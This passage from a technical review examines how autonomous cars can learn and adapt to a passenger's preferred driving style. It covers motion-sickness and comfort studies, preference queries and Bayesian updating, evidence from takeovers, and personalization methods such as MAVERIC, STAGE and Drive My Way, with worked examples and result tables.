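Here a_w is the acceleration after a filter has emphasized the frequencies that make people sick. Doubling the acceleration doubles the dose, and doubling the length of the trip raises it by about 41%. *Frequency Shaping-Based Control Framework for Reducing Motion Sickness in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that ISO 2631-1, the relevant standard, deals mainly with vertical motion, although horizontal motion matters more in cars. *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness* reports that accelerations in ordinary driving fall mostly in a narrow band below 0.1 cycles per second, so a planning model only has to be accurate in that band and may not need an elaborate filter.

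*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows how sickness can enter a reward. It scores each moment for a simulated passenger named Bob as

speed − 2 × forward acceleration − 3 × sideways acceleration − 4 × sickness

where each acceleration counts by its size, whatever its sign, and sickness is a predicted score that depends on the motion so far. One point of sickness costs Bob as much as four units of speed. A maneuver can therefore be acceptable early in the trip and not later, which a reward with only acceleration and jerk would miss. Bob also looks out of the window when his score reaches 0.8 and closes his eyes when it reaches 2. His weights are invented test values, so they say nothing about what real passengers would accept.

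Estimates of how many people would get motion sickness vary widely. *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving* (2026) cites an estimate that 6–10% of American adults in fully automated vehicles would often, usually or always feel some sickness. *Frequency Shaping-Based Control Framework for Reducing Motion Sickness in Autonomous Vehicles* cites a figure of about two-thirds of passengers. The figures may be compatible, since the higher one presumably includes people who would feel sick only occasionally.

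### Closeness, surprise and loss of control

Passengers can also feel uncomfortable without feeling a jolt. *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes ten rides around San Francisco in which two passengers, one in front and one in the back, experienced cautious and careless driving. Participants rated their comfort during the ride on a scale up to 10. The researchers counted both unwanted body movement and a sense of outside risk, such as being too close to the car in front, as discomfort.

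Passengers can also use a handheld control to report discomfort as it happens. Beggiato and colleagues tested this with 28 people aged 20 to 72 in *Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, and looked at their responses again after a year. Discomfort differed strongly between people but was fairly stable over time. This is better evidence of a lasting personal preference than Huang and colleagues' single minute of highway driving per person, and it suggests that a passenger's comfort weights are worth learning.

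Physiological signals could make it unnecessary for passengers to report how they feel. *Safety Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Passenger Physiological States by fNIRS* (2025) used signals from an optical brain scanner in the car's decision-making, and average jerk fell in all three test scenarios. But average jerk was also its measure of comfort, so the smoother driving doesn't show that passengers felt better.

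Rewards usually measure closeness by headway or time-to-collision. *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by He and colleagues, which found that both the smallest gap and the time-to-collision affected how much risk people felt while supervising an automated car. Planners already use these features for safety, but the values acceptable for comfort may differ. A gap that the car's brakes can easily handle may still frighten a passenger who doesn't know how quickly the car will react. A planner that removes unsafe motions before scoring the rest, as Motional's did, would therefore still need a closeness penalty to keep the passenger comfortable.

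Surprise is harder to put in a formula, and neither Bob's score nor the two-penalty reward includes it. Participants in De Winkel and colleagues' study said that not knowing what was coming was uncomfortable in itself. Having their eyes closed must have made this worse, but a passenger reading a phone is in much the same position.

Surprise also helps explain why passengers tolerate less than drivers. A driver expects a turn because they decided to make it, while a passenger has to infer it from the road or only feels it once it starts. According to the neural mismatch theory, people get sick when the motion they sense differs from the motion they expect. *The (in)effectiveness of anticipatory vibrotactile cues in mitigating motion sickness* describes an experiment in which people who controlled their own head motion reported less sickness than people who passively experienced the same motion.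 The difference must therefore come from having control or from knowing what comes next.

Being in control also seems to affect how risky driving feels. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when someone else is in control. If so, a person could be happy with their own driving style but dislike it as a passenger.

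### Riding in a replay of one's own driving

Basu and colleagues tested this by having people ride in their own driving style without knowing it. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals, watching a classroom projection screen. In a later session they rode as passengers through some of the same traffic situations, each in four styles: their own, a defensive one, an aggressive one and another participant's. They rated every ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

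In pilot tests, people recognized their own driving from the clumsy way they had handled the simulator's brakes. To disguise it, Basu and colleagues adjusted the brakes and steering, smoothed out side-to-side wobble on the expressway, changed the scenery and shuffled the order of the rides.

The study compared styles using a defensiveness score, an average of normalized features such as headway, speed in turns and how far before an intersection the driver started braking. By this score, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = .012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own in at least one of the four test situations, which implies that the other six were content with their own in all four.

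When the four situations were analyzed separately, the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the participants' own in only two. In one, a slow car forced a lane change while another car approached fast in the next lane. In the other, the car stopped at a light and then turned left. In a simpler lane change, the preferred style was on average more aggressive than the participants' own. Several of them had driven more cautiously there than the car that was meant to be defensive. One complained that in a replay of their own lane change the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

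In each situation, between 46% and 67% of people failed to identify their own style. People's beliefs about how defensively they drove correlated only .40 with how defensively they really drove, but .86 with the style they preferred. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

The .86 correlation has another possible explanation. Participants gave both ratings in the same short interview, so they may have assumed that a ride resembled their own driving because they had just enjoyed it. If so, the correlation is weak evidence of how people see themselves. The .40 is low but not zero. Participants were right 33% to 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four styles.

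The main result is also less certain than its p-value suggests. The test treated about 60 pairs of scores as independent, although they came from only 15 people. Twelve of the 15 were between 18 and 24. The simulator did not move, so participants felt no acceleration and must have based their ratings mostly on what they could see, such as gaps and speed. They could also only pick the best of four styles, so someone who wanted a car slightly gentler than their own driving might have had to choose between their own style and one that was much too timid.

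### Who wants a gentler car

Most later evidence also indicates that people want an automated car to drive somewhat more gently than they do. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) reports a survey of 352 people by Craig and Nojoumian at Florida Atlantic University. The survey asked people how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive, covering speed, following distance, lane changes and overtaking. Most wanted a less aggressive version of their own style, but those who trusted the technology at least somewhat wanted the car to match it.

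In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) found a similar pattern with written scenarios. They asked 103 people how fast they would drive in each scenario, and how fast they would want an automated car to drive if it let them read but might ask them to take over. They told participants to ignore speeding fines.

| Road and weather | Own speed (km/h) | Preferred speed of the automated car (km/h) |
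|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear | 128.5 | 125.2 |
| Highway, heavy rain | 107.2 | 103.5 |
| Secondary road, clear | 82.7 | 80.1 |
| Secondary road, heavy rain | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| Downtown, clear | 48.7 | 45.7 |
| Downtown, heavy rain | 43.7 | 40.7 |

The gap of about 3 km/h hardly changes from row to row, but it does change with trust. Delmas and colleagues fitted the line

preferred speed − own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust

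with trust on a scale from 1 to 5. People with the least trust wanted the car to drive nearly 8 km/h slower than they would, and people with the most trust wanted almost exactly their own speed. Trust explained about 15% of the variation, so most of the difference between people had other causes.

Both studies relied on people's own descriptions of how they drive, which Basu and colleagues' results suggest may be unreliable. In the two situations where the preference for a gentler car was significant, several of their participants thought they drove more defensively than they did. If survey respondents make the same mistake, someone who asks for a car that drives "like me" may want one that drives more gently than they do, and surveys would understate the gap between how people drive and how they want the car to drive.

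Trust also matters when people experience the automation. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, 2022) used a simulator to study cars that adapt their style while a driver supervises. It found that trust played an important role in both preferences and takeovers. The traffic scenario and the car's aggressiveness were also among the main factors correlated with preference. Trust is therefore the most consistent explanation for why some people want their own style and others don't. It is unclear whether trust shapes preference or the reverse, though, since a car that drives the way someone likes will probably also earn their trust.

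The type of simulator explains less. Basu and colleagues' simulator didn't move, but *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022) also found a preference for defensive driving in a simulator with a full motion system. Its 24 participants rode through English villages and countryside in recordings of one defensive and one aggressive driver, and in a car driven by a learned controller. The odds of a higher comfort rating were about four times as great for the defensive driver as for the aggressive one. *Holistic Vehicle Instrumentation for Assessing Driver Driving Styles* describes an experiment in a real car by Yusof and colleagues, who used a questionnaire to classify participants as assertive or defensive drivers. Those participants also preferred a defensive style, though their preferences varied somewhat with their own style.

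The 2022 experiment also had participants rate comfort and naturalness, defined as closeness to their own driving, about a week apart. Those who scored high on a thrill-seeking questionnaire found the aggressive and defensive drivers about equally natural but the defensive driver more comfortable. This supports the suspicion that asking both questions in one interview inflated Basu and colleagues' .86, though only indirectly, because neither recording showed the participants' own driving.

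Peng and colleagues also recorded most participants driving the route themselves, and their 2025 analysis compares those drives with the three automated ones. Participants were more comfortable when the automated car's speed, forward jerk and heading were closer to their own, but also when its sideways jerk differed more from theirs. The car was probably smoother than the person in those cases, though the measure does not show the direction of the difference. Together, these similarities explained just 4% of the variation in comfort ratings, so resemblance to a passenger's own driving is a poor guide to their comfort. The route had no traffic to interact with, and resemblance might matter more when other cars are close.

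The findings on age are the most contradictory. Peng and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Hartwich and colleagues in which people aged 25 to 35 preferred a replay of their own driving, while people aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster driving. Encyclopedia.pub describes two other studies that seem to show the reverse. Younger drivers preferred a defensive style to their own, and older drivers preferred their own style to a more aggressive one.

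The driving styles on offer may explain much of this, since each study compared a person's own style with at most two others. An older driver who has slowed down with age could easily prefer a younger person's pace and still dislike an aggressive car. A young driver may pick their own style only because the study didn't offer a gentler one.

Traffic also affects preferences, though probably more for maneuvers than for speed. Delmas and colleagues found nearly the same gap in rain and in clear weather, but they also describe an overtaking experiment in which people preferred their own style more strongly when a car was approaching at 160 km/h in the next lane than when that lane was empty. Basu and colleagues' participants tended to prefer a more defensive style in a similar situation, so the two results are not fully consistent.

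Two studies offer only limited evidence about which driving style people prefer. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers preferred the more automated of two systems even though it changed lanes quite differently from them. They may well have preferred it because it required less intervention. Newman's *What humans want, in an automated vehicle* reports that University of Michigan researchers showed over 440 drivers videos filmed from the front seat of an automated car. The drivers felt safer in cars that seemed considerate, self-controlled and stable, even if they scored low on those traits themselves. This agrees with the general preference for gentler driving, but people who feel safe during a video may not want to ride that way every day.

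### What demonstrations can and cannot reveal

A recording of someone driving is still useful for learning how they want to be driven. In Delmas and colleagues' scenarios, heavy rain lowered people's own highway speed by 21.2 km/h and their preferred speed for the automated car by 21.7 km/h. If real driving shows the same pattern, a car could learn from demonstrations how a person adjusts to rain or a busy road, then apply a small correction because they are now a passenger.

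Recordings of a person driving all reflect the weights they use as a driver, so even many recordings can't show how those weights change when the person is a passenger. For example, the hurried driver behind the slow truck had weights of 0.5 for delay and 1 for closeness, which made overtaking 86% likely. If this person's closeness weight rose to 3 in the passenger seat, overtaking would score −3.6 and waiting −3.0, so they would choose overtaking only 35% of the time. A car that used the driving weights would overtake, although its passenger would usually prefer to wait.

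Other preferences may hardly show up in demonstrations. Drivers get less motion sickness than passengers, so a person who gets sick easily may have little reason to avoid slow swaying when driving. IRL could then give sickness a weight near zero for the passengers who mind it most. Demonstrations also show little about how much a person minds being surprised by a maneuver, because drivers know what they are about to do.

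Asking people to drive the way they would like to be driven probably won't solve the problem. Basu and colleagues doubt that people can do this, and participants in their study often failed to recognize their own driving style. The researchers suggest combining demonstrations with other input, such as people's reactions to rides they have experienced.

The usual test of a personalized car would not reveal the mistake either. It measures how closely a model copies a driver's recorded style, so the car that overtakes the truck would get an excellent score. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* criticizes earlier work for using this measure without checking whether the driver is more satisfied.

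## Learning from comparisons, ratings and takeovers

A passenger who can't demonstrate the driving they want can usually say which of two drives they prefer. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed a way to learn a reward function from such answers. They point out that people often find it hard to perform the motion they want, such as an aggressive maneuver, and to say how much reward a drive deserves.

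### From an answer to a set of weights

The car starts with a probability for every set of weights that the passenger might have, and then repeats four steps:

1. Generate two drives that begin in the same traffic situation.
2. Show both to the passenger and ask which one they prefer. This is a preference query.
3. Multiply the probability of each set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the noisily rational formula supplies the chances.
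4. Use the new probabilities to choose the next pair of drives.

Suppose a car behind the slow truck knows only that its passenger has either the cautious driver's weights (0.2 for delay, 2 for closeness) or the hurried driver's (0.5 and 1), and considers both equally likely. The car shows both ways of dealing with the truck, and the passenger picks waiting. A cautious passenger would do so 76.8% of the time and a hurried one 14.2% of the time, so

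P(cautious | waiting) = 0.768 / (0.768 + 0.142) ≈ 84%

If the passenger had chosen to overtake, the probability of "cautious" would have fallen to 21%. After the passenger chooses to wait once, it is 84%. Choosing to wait again raises it to 97%, while choosing to overtake the second time lowers it to 59%, not far from where it started.

### Choosing the next question

Almost any sensible question would separate two passengers as different as these. Real rewards have more features, and their weights can take any value, so the choice of question matters more. Sadigh and colleagues choose the pair of drives with the greatest expected volume removal. After an answer, each set of weights keeps a share of its probability equal to the chance that it would have produced that answer, and the rest counts as removed. The expected amount removed is

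V = 1 − Σ p²

where p is the current probability of each answer and the sum runs over the answers. With two drives, V reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both answers are equally likely.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found that this rule gives the highest possible score to a useless question, a choice between two identical drives, because both answers are equally likely. They argue that the rule works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on a lower-scoring question first. Even when the drives differ, the question can be nearly impossible to answer. For a robot that can move at 0 to 10 m/s, the rule can lead to a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s.

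They recommend choosing the question with the most information gain instead:

I = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50–50 choice and 0 for a certain one. The first term is the car's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how unsure the passenger would be, averaged over the possible weights w. A good question is therefore one whose answer the car can't predict but the passenger can easily give.

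The table compares the two rules on three questions about the truck. In the last question, waiting takes 12 seconds instead of 6, and overtaking adds 2.4 units of closeness instead of 1.2.

| Question | Cautious passenger picks waiting | Hurried passenger picks waiting | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical drives | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| Wait or overtake | 77% | 14% | 0.496 | 0.31 bits |
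| Wait or overtake, doubled | 92% | 3% | 0.498 | 0.70 bits |

(For the identical drives, "picks waiting" means picking the first one.) Volume removal ranks the useless question first and barely distinguishes the other two. Information gain ranks the useless question last and strongly favors the higher-stakes question, because both passengers would find it easier to answer. According to Bıyık and colleagues, information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal.

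Later experiments support the change. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two rules with simulated and real users on several robot tasks, including driving. With information gain, users gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions, and learning was faster. Letting users answer "About Equal" helped volume removal a lot, but learning was still faster with information gain.

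An informative question can still show driving that nobody would want. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) deals with this by showing only drives that are the best under some set of weights, so each looks like something a driver might do on purpose.

Information about the weights is also of little use if it wouldn't change how the car drives. On a wide road where the car can overtake without getting much closer to other vehicles, both passengers would want to overtake, so the car should do the same for either one. *Active Preference Learning* (2020) therefore picks the pair of drives with the greatest regret, meaning the loss from choosing one when the other is right. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites evidence that rules based mainly on uncertainty about the weights can be suboptimal.

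The car also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty, for example for the passenger's time, and the car stops when the expected benefit is smaller than the penalty. In the truck example, the original question is worth 0.31 bits at the start. Once the car is 97% sure that the passenger is cautious, the same question is worth only 0.04 bits.

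### How many questions, and how good a result

Real passengers have answered only short series of questions. In a test described in Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), each person answered 10. The program began from a reference distribution over weights, so the answers only had to adjust it. Participants then rated drives based on their learned weights, on slightly altered weights and on very different ones, and they preferred the learned weights. But most people got very similar weights, and Sadigh concludes that the study doesn't yet show that the method can personalize a car. She attributes this to the features and the simulator. The shared starting distribution may also have contributed, since 10 answers can shift it only by a limited amount.

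Researchers can ask simulated passengers as many questions as they like, and already know the passengers' true weights. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) used 100 simulated passengers in a driving simulator, chose questions in batches, and compared methods after 30 questions. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) explains that working out the best next question takes time, so choosing several at once can save computation but requires more questions overall.

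These simulations often measure accuracy by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. An alignment of 1 means that the exchange rates match exactly, but a high alignment can still hide large differences in behavior. The cautious and hurried passengers have an alignment of 0.93, yet one would overtake the truck 23% of the time and the other 86%. Alignment also depends on the units, and measuring delay in tens of seconds instead of seconds lowers it to 0.83 for the same two passengers. *Active Preference Learning* avoids the problem by comparing the resulting paths, which are also what a passenger would judge.

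### Asking why

A comparison shows which drive a person prefers but often doesn't show why. Suppose overtaking the truck also requires hard acceleration, and the passenger prefers to wait. If the closeness bothered them, the car should wait for a bigger gap, but if the acceleration did, it could overtake in the same gap and accelerate more gently.

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison with a second question: which feature was most responsible for the preference? They assume that the chance of naming feature f is proportional to

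exp(β · w_f · |difference in f between the two drives|)

where w_f is the importance of the feature and β is how reliably people answer. A feature is therefore a likely answer if the person cares about it and the two drives differ in it.

Ten students answered 20 comparisons with this extra question and 20 without it. The program learned one reward from each set, and the students then chose between the resulting drives in 10 new situations. They chose the drive learned with the extra question 74% of the time, and rated it higher both for matching what they wanted and for combining safety with efficiency. They also said they found the extra work useful. The test wasn't quite even, because 20 comparisons with the extra question produce up to 40 answers.

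In a pilot test, people answered the comparisons much more consistently when the feature question followed. The estimated reliability was 5.65 with the question and 1.6 without it. If two drives differed by half a point of reward, a person would pick the better one 94% of the time with the question and 69% without it. Thinking about reasons may have helped, but Basu and colleagues point out that their program also chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are probably easier to compare.

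The two answers can also give the same information. The model treats them as independent given the weights, so choosing to wait and then naming closeness as the reason counts as two pieces of evidence. When the only trade-off is between delay and closeness, closeness is the only reason to wait, so the second answer adds nothing. The model would then put the probability that the passenger is cautious at 97% instead of the correct 84%.

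Letting people skip the feature question when they were unsure helped in simulation. After 40 questions, the program gave the true weights a probability of 0.016, compared with 0.012 without the option to skip. Surprisingly, the probability was only 0.003 when the program also accounted for possible skips while choosing its questions. Basu and colleagues suspect that this model of skipping works badly with volume removal, the rule they used to select questions.

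### Preferences that shift with the situation

The same passenger might be content to wait behind the truck at first but want to overtake after another driver cuts in. A program that assumes one fixed set of weights would treat the second answer as a mistake. This is how the probability of "cautious" ends up at 59% in the truck example, even if the passenger was entirely consistent both before and after the other driver cut in. Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, makes this point about single comparisons in general.

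In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues learn two sets of weights, which could represent calm and rushed driving. They also learn a rule for how events move a person from one set to the other. Each query begins with a clip of a driving situation, such as a car merging aggressively in front. The person then chooses between two ways to continue, watches the chosen one, and chooses again from where it ended. The second choice can show whether the first few seconds changed what the person wants.

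This takes far more questions. The simulations ran for hundreds of queries when users never made mistakes, and for up to 2,000 when they sometimes did. No passenger would answer that many. For the 10 real participants, the researchers first used 50 queries to learn a general starting point, as Sadigh had done with her reference distribution.

The two sets of weights learned for each person differed by only 6% to 12% in average reward. Participants rated drives based on either set above drives based on altered weights, but their preference between the two sets did not clearly depend on what had just happened. This is weak evidence that preferences are stable. Basu and colleagues say their simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry or frustrated. They also say most of the questions went into finding weights for legal driving, which left few to distinguish between legal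 styles.

### What a clip leaves out

People in these experiments mostly judged short simulator clips, which don't convey acceleration. A jolt of 2 m/s² that lasts half a second changes the car's speed by at most 1 m/s. A viewer would barely notice that on a screen, but a passenger would certainly feel it. The car could also learn little about comfort from the clips because the rewards didn't include acceleration or jerk as features. The 2018 study used seven features and the study of shifting preferences used five. These included speed, lane position and distance to other cars.

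Comparing real rides would solve this but take a long time. Basu and colleagues used expressway rides of about four minutes in the experiment where people rode in replays of their own driving. Twenty comparisons between rides of that length would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, and the passenger would have to remember the first ride of each pair while judging the second. A reasonable compromise might be to learn preferences about gaps and speed from clips, and set the limits on acceleration and jerk from studies in which people feel the motion.

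A passenger's answers can also change from one trip to the next, because they are late or have come to trust the car. Bayes' rule with fixed weights never discounts old answers. After two votes for waiting, the truck passenger would have to pick overtaking three times before "hurried" became more likely. If the car moved its probabilities a tenth of the way back to 50–50 before each new ride, two votes for overtaking would be enough. But it would also lose some of what it had learned about passengers who hadn't changed. Beggiato and colleagues found that discomfort was fairly stable over a year, so the car can probably discount old answers about comfort slowly, while a preference about delay may depend on the day.

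### Evidence from takeovers

Questions take up a passenger's time, so an alternative is to learn from what people do anyway, such as braking, pressing the accelerator, taking the wheel or rating the ride at the end. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* lists physical corrections and emergency stops among the feedback from which a robot can learn a reward. A single takeover can be about as informative as an answer to a question. Suppose that when the car pulls out to overtake the truck, a cautious supervising driver brakes 30% of the time and a hurried one 5% of the time. If the driver brakes, the probability that they are cautious rises from 50% to 86%.

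Distrust weakens this evidence. A hurried driver might make the same pass themselves but doubt that the car has seen the oncoming van. If distrust makes both kinds of driver brake on a further 20% of occasions, the same takeover raises the probability that the driver is cautious only to 67%. A car that ignored distrust would become too timid for a driver who wanted the maneuver and would have accepted it once they trusted the system. This is a realistic possibility, since Sajednia and colleagues found a link between trust and takeovers.

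Silence is even harder to interpret. With the original figures, each time the driver lets the car overtake, the probability that the driver is "hurried" rises slightly, and it would reach 95% after ten passes without braking. But suppose both kinds of driver watch the road during only a tenth of these passes, and never brake when they aren't watching. The probability after ten passes without braking should then be just 56%. A car that treated silence as approval would drive closer and closer to other vehicles while its driver was looking at a phone, which is when a close pass is most dangerous.

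Pressing the accelerator is ambiguous in a similar way. A driver who does so behind the truck may want a shorter headway, or may only be closing a gap before someone else moves into it. A bored driver may take over just to have something to do. Recording what happens next would help, since a driver who overtakes at once has given a short demonstration, while one who stays behind the truck probably wasn't objecting to the wait.

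Traffic can also cause a takeover or a bad rating that has nothing to do with the car's style. If a truck swerves, cautious and hurried drivers will both brake, so the car should not use that reaction to infer which kind of driver it is carrying. A low rating after a trip in heavy traffic may likewise reflect the traffic. The car could compare each reaction with how other people react on the same road in similar traffic, and learn only from the difference. Another problem is that a single rating covers a whole trip. Basu and colleagues had people think aloud during their rides, which at least links a complaint to a moment.

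A formula can also replace people in making the comparisons. Liu and colleagues trained their style scale on pairs of driving moments that a formula had labeled as more or less aggressive. The formula adds points for speed and throttle and, when another vehicle is within 20 metres, for being close to it and for moving away from the lane line. Labeling this way takes little effort, and it could supply the many comparisons that preference fine-tuning of a large driving network needs. But the labels reflect the formula's definition of aggressiveness, which can add points for moving over to give a parked van more room. Users express their own preference only when they set the slider.

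Takeovers also show only how people react to what the car does, so however much data it collects, a car that always waits behind trucks will never learn from them whether its driver would have accepted an overtake. A comparison can include a drive that the car would not currently choose. The two could therefore be used together, with takeovers showing where the car may have misjudged someone and a question finding out why. After the driver brakes during a pass, the car might ask whether the gap, the speed or another vehicle was the reason. It would have to wait until the end of the trip, because someone who has just taken over needs to watch the road, but by then they may not remember the moment well.

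## Fitting one driving system to one person

A car has to adapt its driving to what it learns about a passenger, but no manufacturer can build and test a separate driving network for every customer. Researchers therefore train one system and leave part of it adjustable. There are four common ways to do this.

| Method | What goes in | What engineers train | What changes at run time | What a new user provides |
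|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | Recordings of the user driving | The user's own reward weights | The weights | Recorded driving, ideally on many kinds of road |
| User vector | Recorded driving or a questionnaire | A shared network and a short list of numbers for each user | The list of numbers | About 10 minutes of driving, or a questionnaire |
| Dial | A number or a label | A shared network | The setting | Only the setting |
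| Instructions | Speech or text | A language model, unless they use an existing one | Controller settings or the choice of maneuver | A sentence, and perhaps feedback afterwards |

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024) object in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* that individual models need a lot of data from each user and become inefficient as the number of users grows. This is a fair objection to separate networks but not to separate reward weights, since a dozen weights take up almost no memory. The bigger problem with separate weights is that a few minutes of highway driving reveal little about how someone turns left across traffic. A shared network can fill such gaps with data from other people who drive similarly.

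### Three numbers for a driver

*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) represents each driver by a vector of three numbers. A network uses the vector and the current traffic to predict the driver's following distance, speed and timing of lane changes, and ordinary controllers then steer and accelerate to match those predictions. The network also learns to predict the driver's score on an aggressive-driving questionnaire from the vector alone.

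Thirty people each drove for 10 minutes on a two-lane highway in a moving simulator to provide training data for the network. For 24 new people, the researchers froze the network and fitted only the three numbers. The resulting car matched a new driver's average speed with 93.6% accuracy and number of lane changes with 81.0% accuracy.

The vector can also be adjusted after fitting. Moving it in the direction that raises the predicted questionnaire score makes the car more aggressive, and moving it the other way makes the car more cautious. Participants noticed the difference in both directions. This adjustment is a way to account for the driver now being a passenger, but how far to move the vector is still unknown. More than 20% of participants preferred the aggressive version and more than 25% preferred the cautious one, so a single correction would not suit everyone.

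In this experiment, "aggressive" mostly meant fast. Average speed ranged from 54.5 mph at the cautious end to 78.6 mph at the aggressive end, on a road with a 55 mph limit. The smallest gap to the car ahead did not change significantly, probably because drivers could always overtake instead of following closely. Training in dense traffic might well have given "aggressive" a different meaning.

### Labels and sliders

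A car with a style setting needs no data from the user beyond the setting they choose. Tesla's speed profiles, such as Chill and Hurry, work this way, as do the relaxed, standard and aggressive "personalities" in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Two owners who pick the same setting get the same style, even if their own driving differs.

Hao and colleagues tested labels of this kind on four driving networks. They gave each network an extra input that marked the scene as aggressive, normal or conservative, and scored the results out of 100 for safety, progress, comfort and fit to the style. Three of the four improved. The best, DiffusionDrive, rose from 79.3 to 84.1, while a simple network without cameras fell from 63.7 to 60.0.

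This improvement probably does not reflect personalization. The labels came from the human's driving in the same clip that the network had to reproduce, so an "aggressive" label revealed part of the answer. When Hao and colleagues gave DiffusionDrive the same label for every scene, it scored 83.0 with "aggressive" and 83.9 with "conservative", so most of the gain remained even though the label was often wrong. The labels may have helped mainly during training, by separating examples in which people did different things in similar situations.

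STAGE, by Liu and colleagues, replaces the three labels with a slider from −1 to 1. The training has four parts:

1. People drive in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, deliberately varying their style.
2. A formula ranks pairs of recorded moments by aggressiveness.
3. An encoder learns to give each moment a style value V that agrees with the rankings. It also learns some hidden numbers for everything else, such as the steering needed to follow a roundabout.
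4. The driving network learns to reproduce each recorded action from the scene, the style value and the hidden numbers.

Part 3 uses the noisily rational formula, with style values in place of rewards. When the car is in use, the program no longer needs the encoder. It sets the hidden numbers to zero and takes V from the slider.

Liu and colleagues describe the style value as monotonic, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to more aggressive driving. The training encourages this for the recorded moments, but it doesn't guarantee that moving the slider up always makes the car more aggressive. The evidence that it does is mostly a few illustrated examples. In one, the car stays behind other traffic at a low setting and overtakes at a high one. They also acknowledge that the same setting can seem aggressive in one situation and timid in another, so a driver might have to keep adjusting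 it.

They compared the average share of a route that each method completed safely, over 20 random simulated scenes:

| Method | Style control | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | None | 51.0% |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | None | 42.6% |
| Imitation with hidden numbers (CVAE) | None | 83.4% |
| CVAE with labels | Three labels | 78.6% |
| Plain imitation with a style value | Slider | 62.1% |
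| STAGE | Slider | 92.1% |

STAGE's results had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so with 20 scenes its lead over the CVAE could be chance. The hidden numbers seem to matter more than the slider, since both methods with neither a CVAE nor a style value did badly, and adding only the style value still left the car at 62.1%. Liu and colleagues do not report results by slider position, so it is unclear whether the car is as safe at 1 as at −1.

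### Long-term habits and short-term instructions

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) handles a person's usual driving style separately from their instructions for the day. It can therefore represent someone who usually drives gently but is late today, which a slider position can't. The system starts from SimLingo, a vision-language-action model (a network that turns camera images and text into driving), and adds small corrections to the speed and steering that SimLingo would have chosen.

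For the long-term part, 30 people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. Each then drove 20 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. One network turns the questionnaire into a vector, and another does the same for a stretch of driving. Training moves the two vectors closer if they come from the same person and further apart if they come from different people. A new user therefore only has to fill in the questionnaire.

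The researchers then fine-tuned the driving by trial and error. For each situation, the system tries four actions, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. An action scores well if it resembles what the driver did. To make the network use the vector, the researchers also trained it with the vector of a very different driver, using a rescaled version of the original action as the target. The published scaling factor appears to be inverted. If the first driver's average action is twice as strong as the second's, the formula doubles the action when it should halve it. This is presumably a misprint, since the finished system distinguishes between drivers.

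Spoken or written instructions work through a different reward:

R = w_s·R_safety + w_e·R_efficiency + w_c·R_comfort

R_safety is 1 if the time-to-collision is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. R_efficiency is highest at a preferred speed, and R_comfort is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. A large language model proposes the weights, thresholds and preferred speed for each instruction and scene, and experts review them. This happens during training, while in use the network receives a sentence such as "I'm late for work".

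Wang and colleagues tested the instructions on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, where the car's actions determine what it meets next. They stopped each route at the first collision. The baselines were SimLingo, a version with StyleDrive's three labels, and their own system with fixed weights. Each cell gives the result for aggressive instructions, followed by the result for conservative ones.

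| System | Driving score | Successful routes | Speed (m/s) | Headway (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 78.6 / 78.2 | 65.8% / 65.6% | 7.66 / 7.21 | 26.0 / 29.1 |
| StyleDrive labels | 75.7 / 77.0 | 60.9% / 62.0% | 7.23 / 6.82 | 25.0 / 27.2 |
| Drive My Way, fixed weights | 82.2 / 81.5 | 71.0% / 71.1% | 7.86 / 7.75 | 26.5 / 26.9 |
| Drive My Way | 79.5 / 82.7 | 67.4% / 71.6% | 7.72 / 6.18 | 26.4 / 30.1 |

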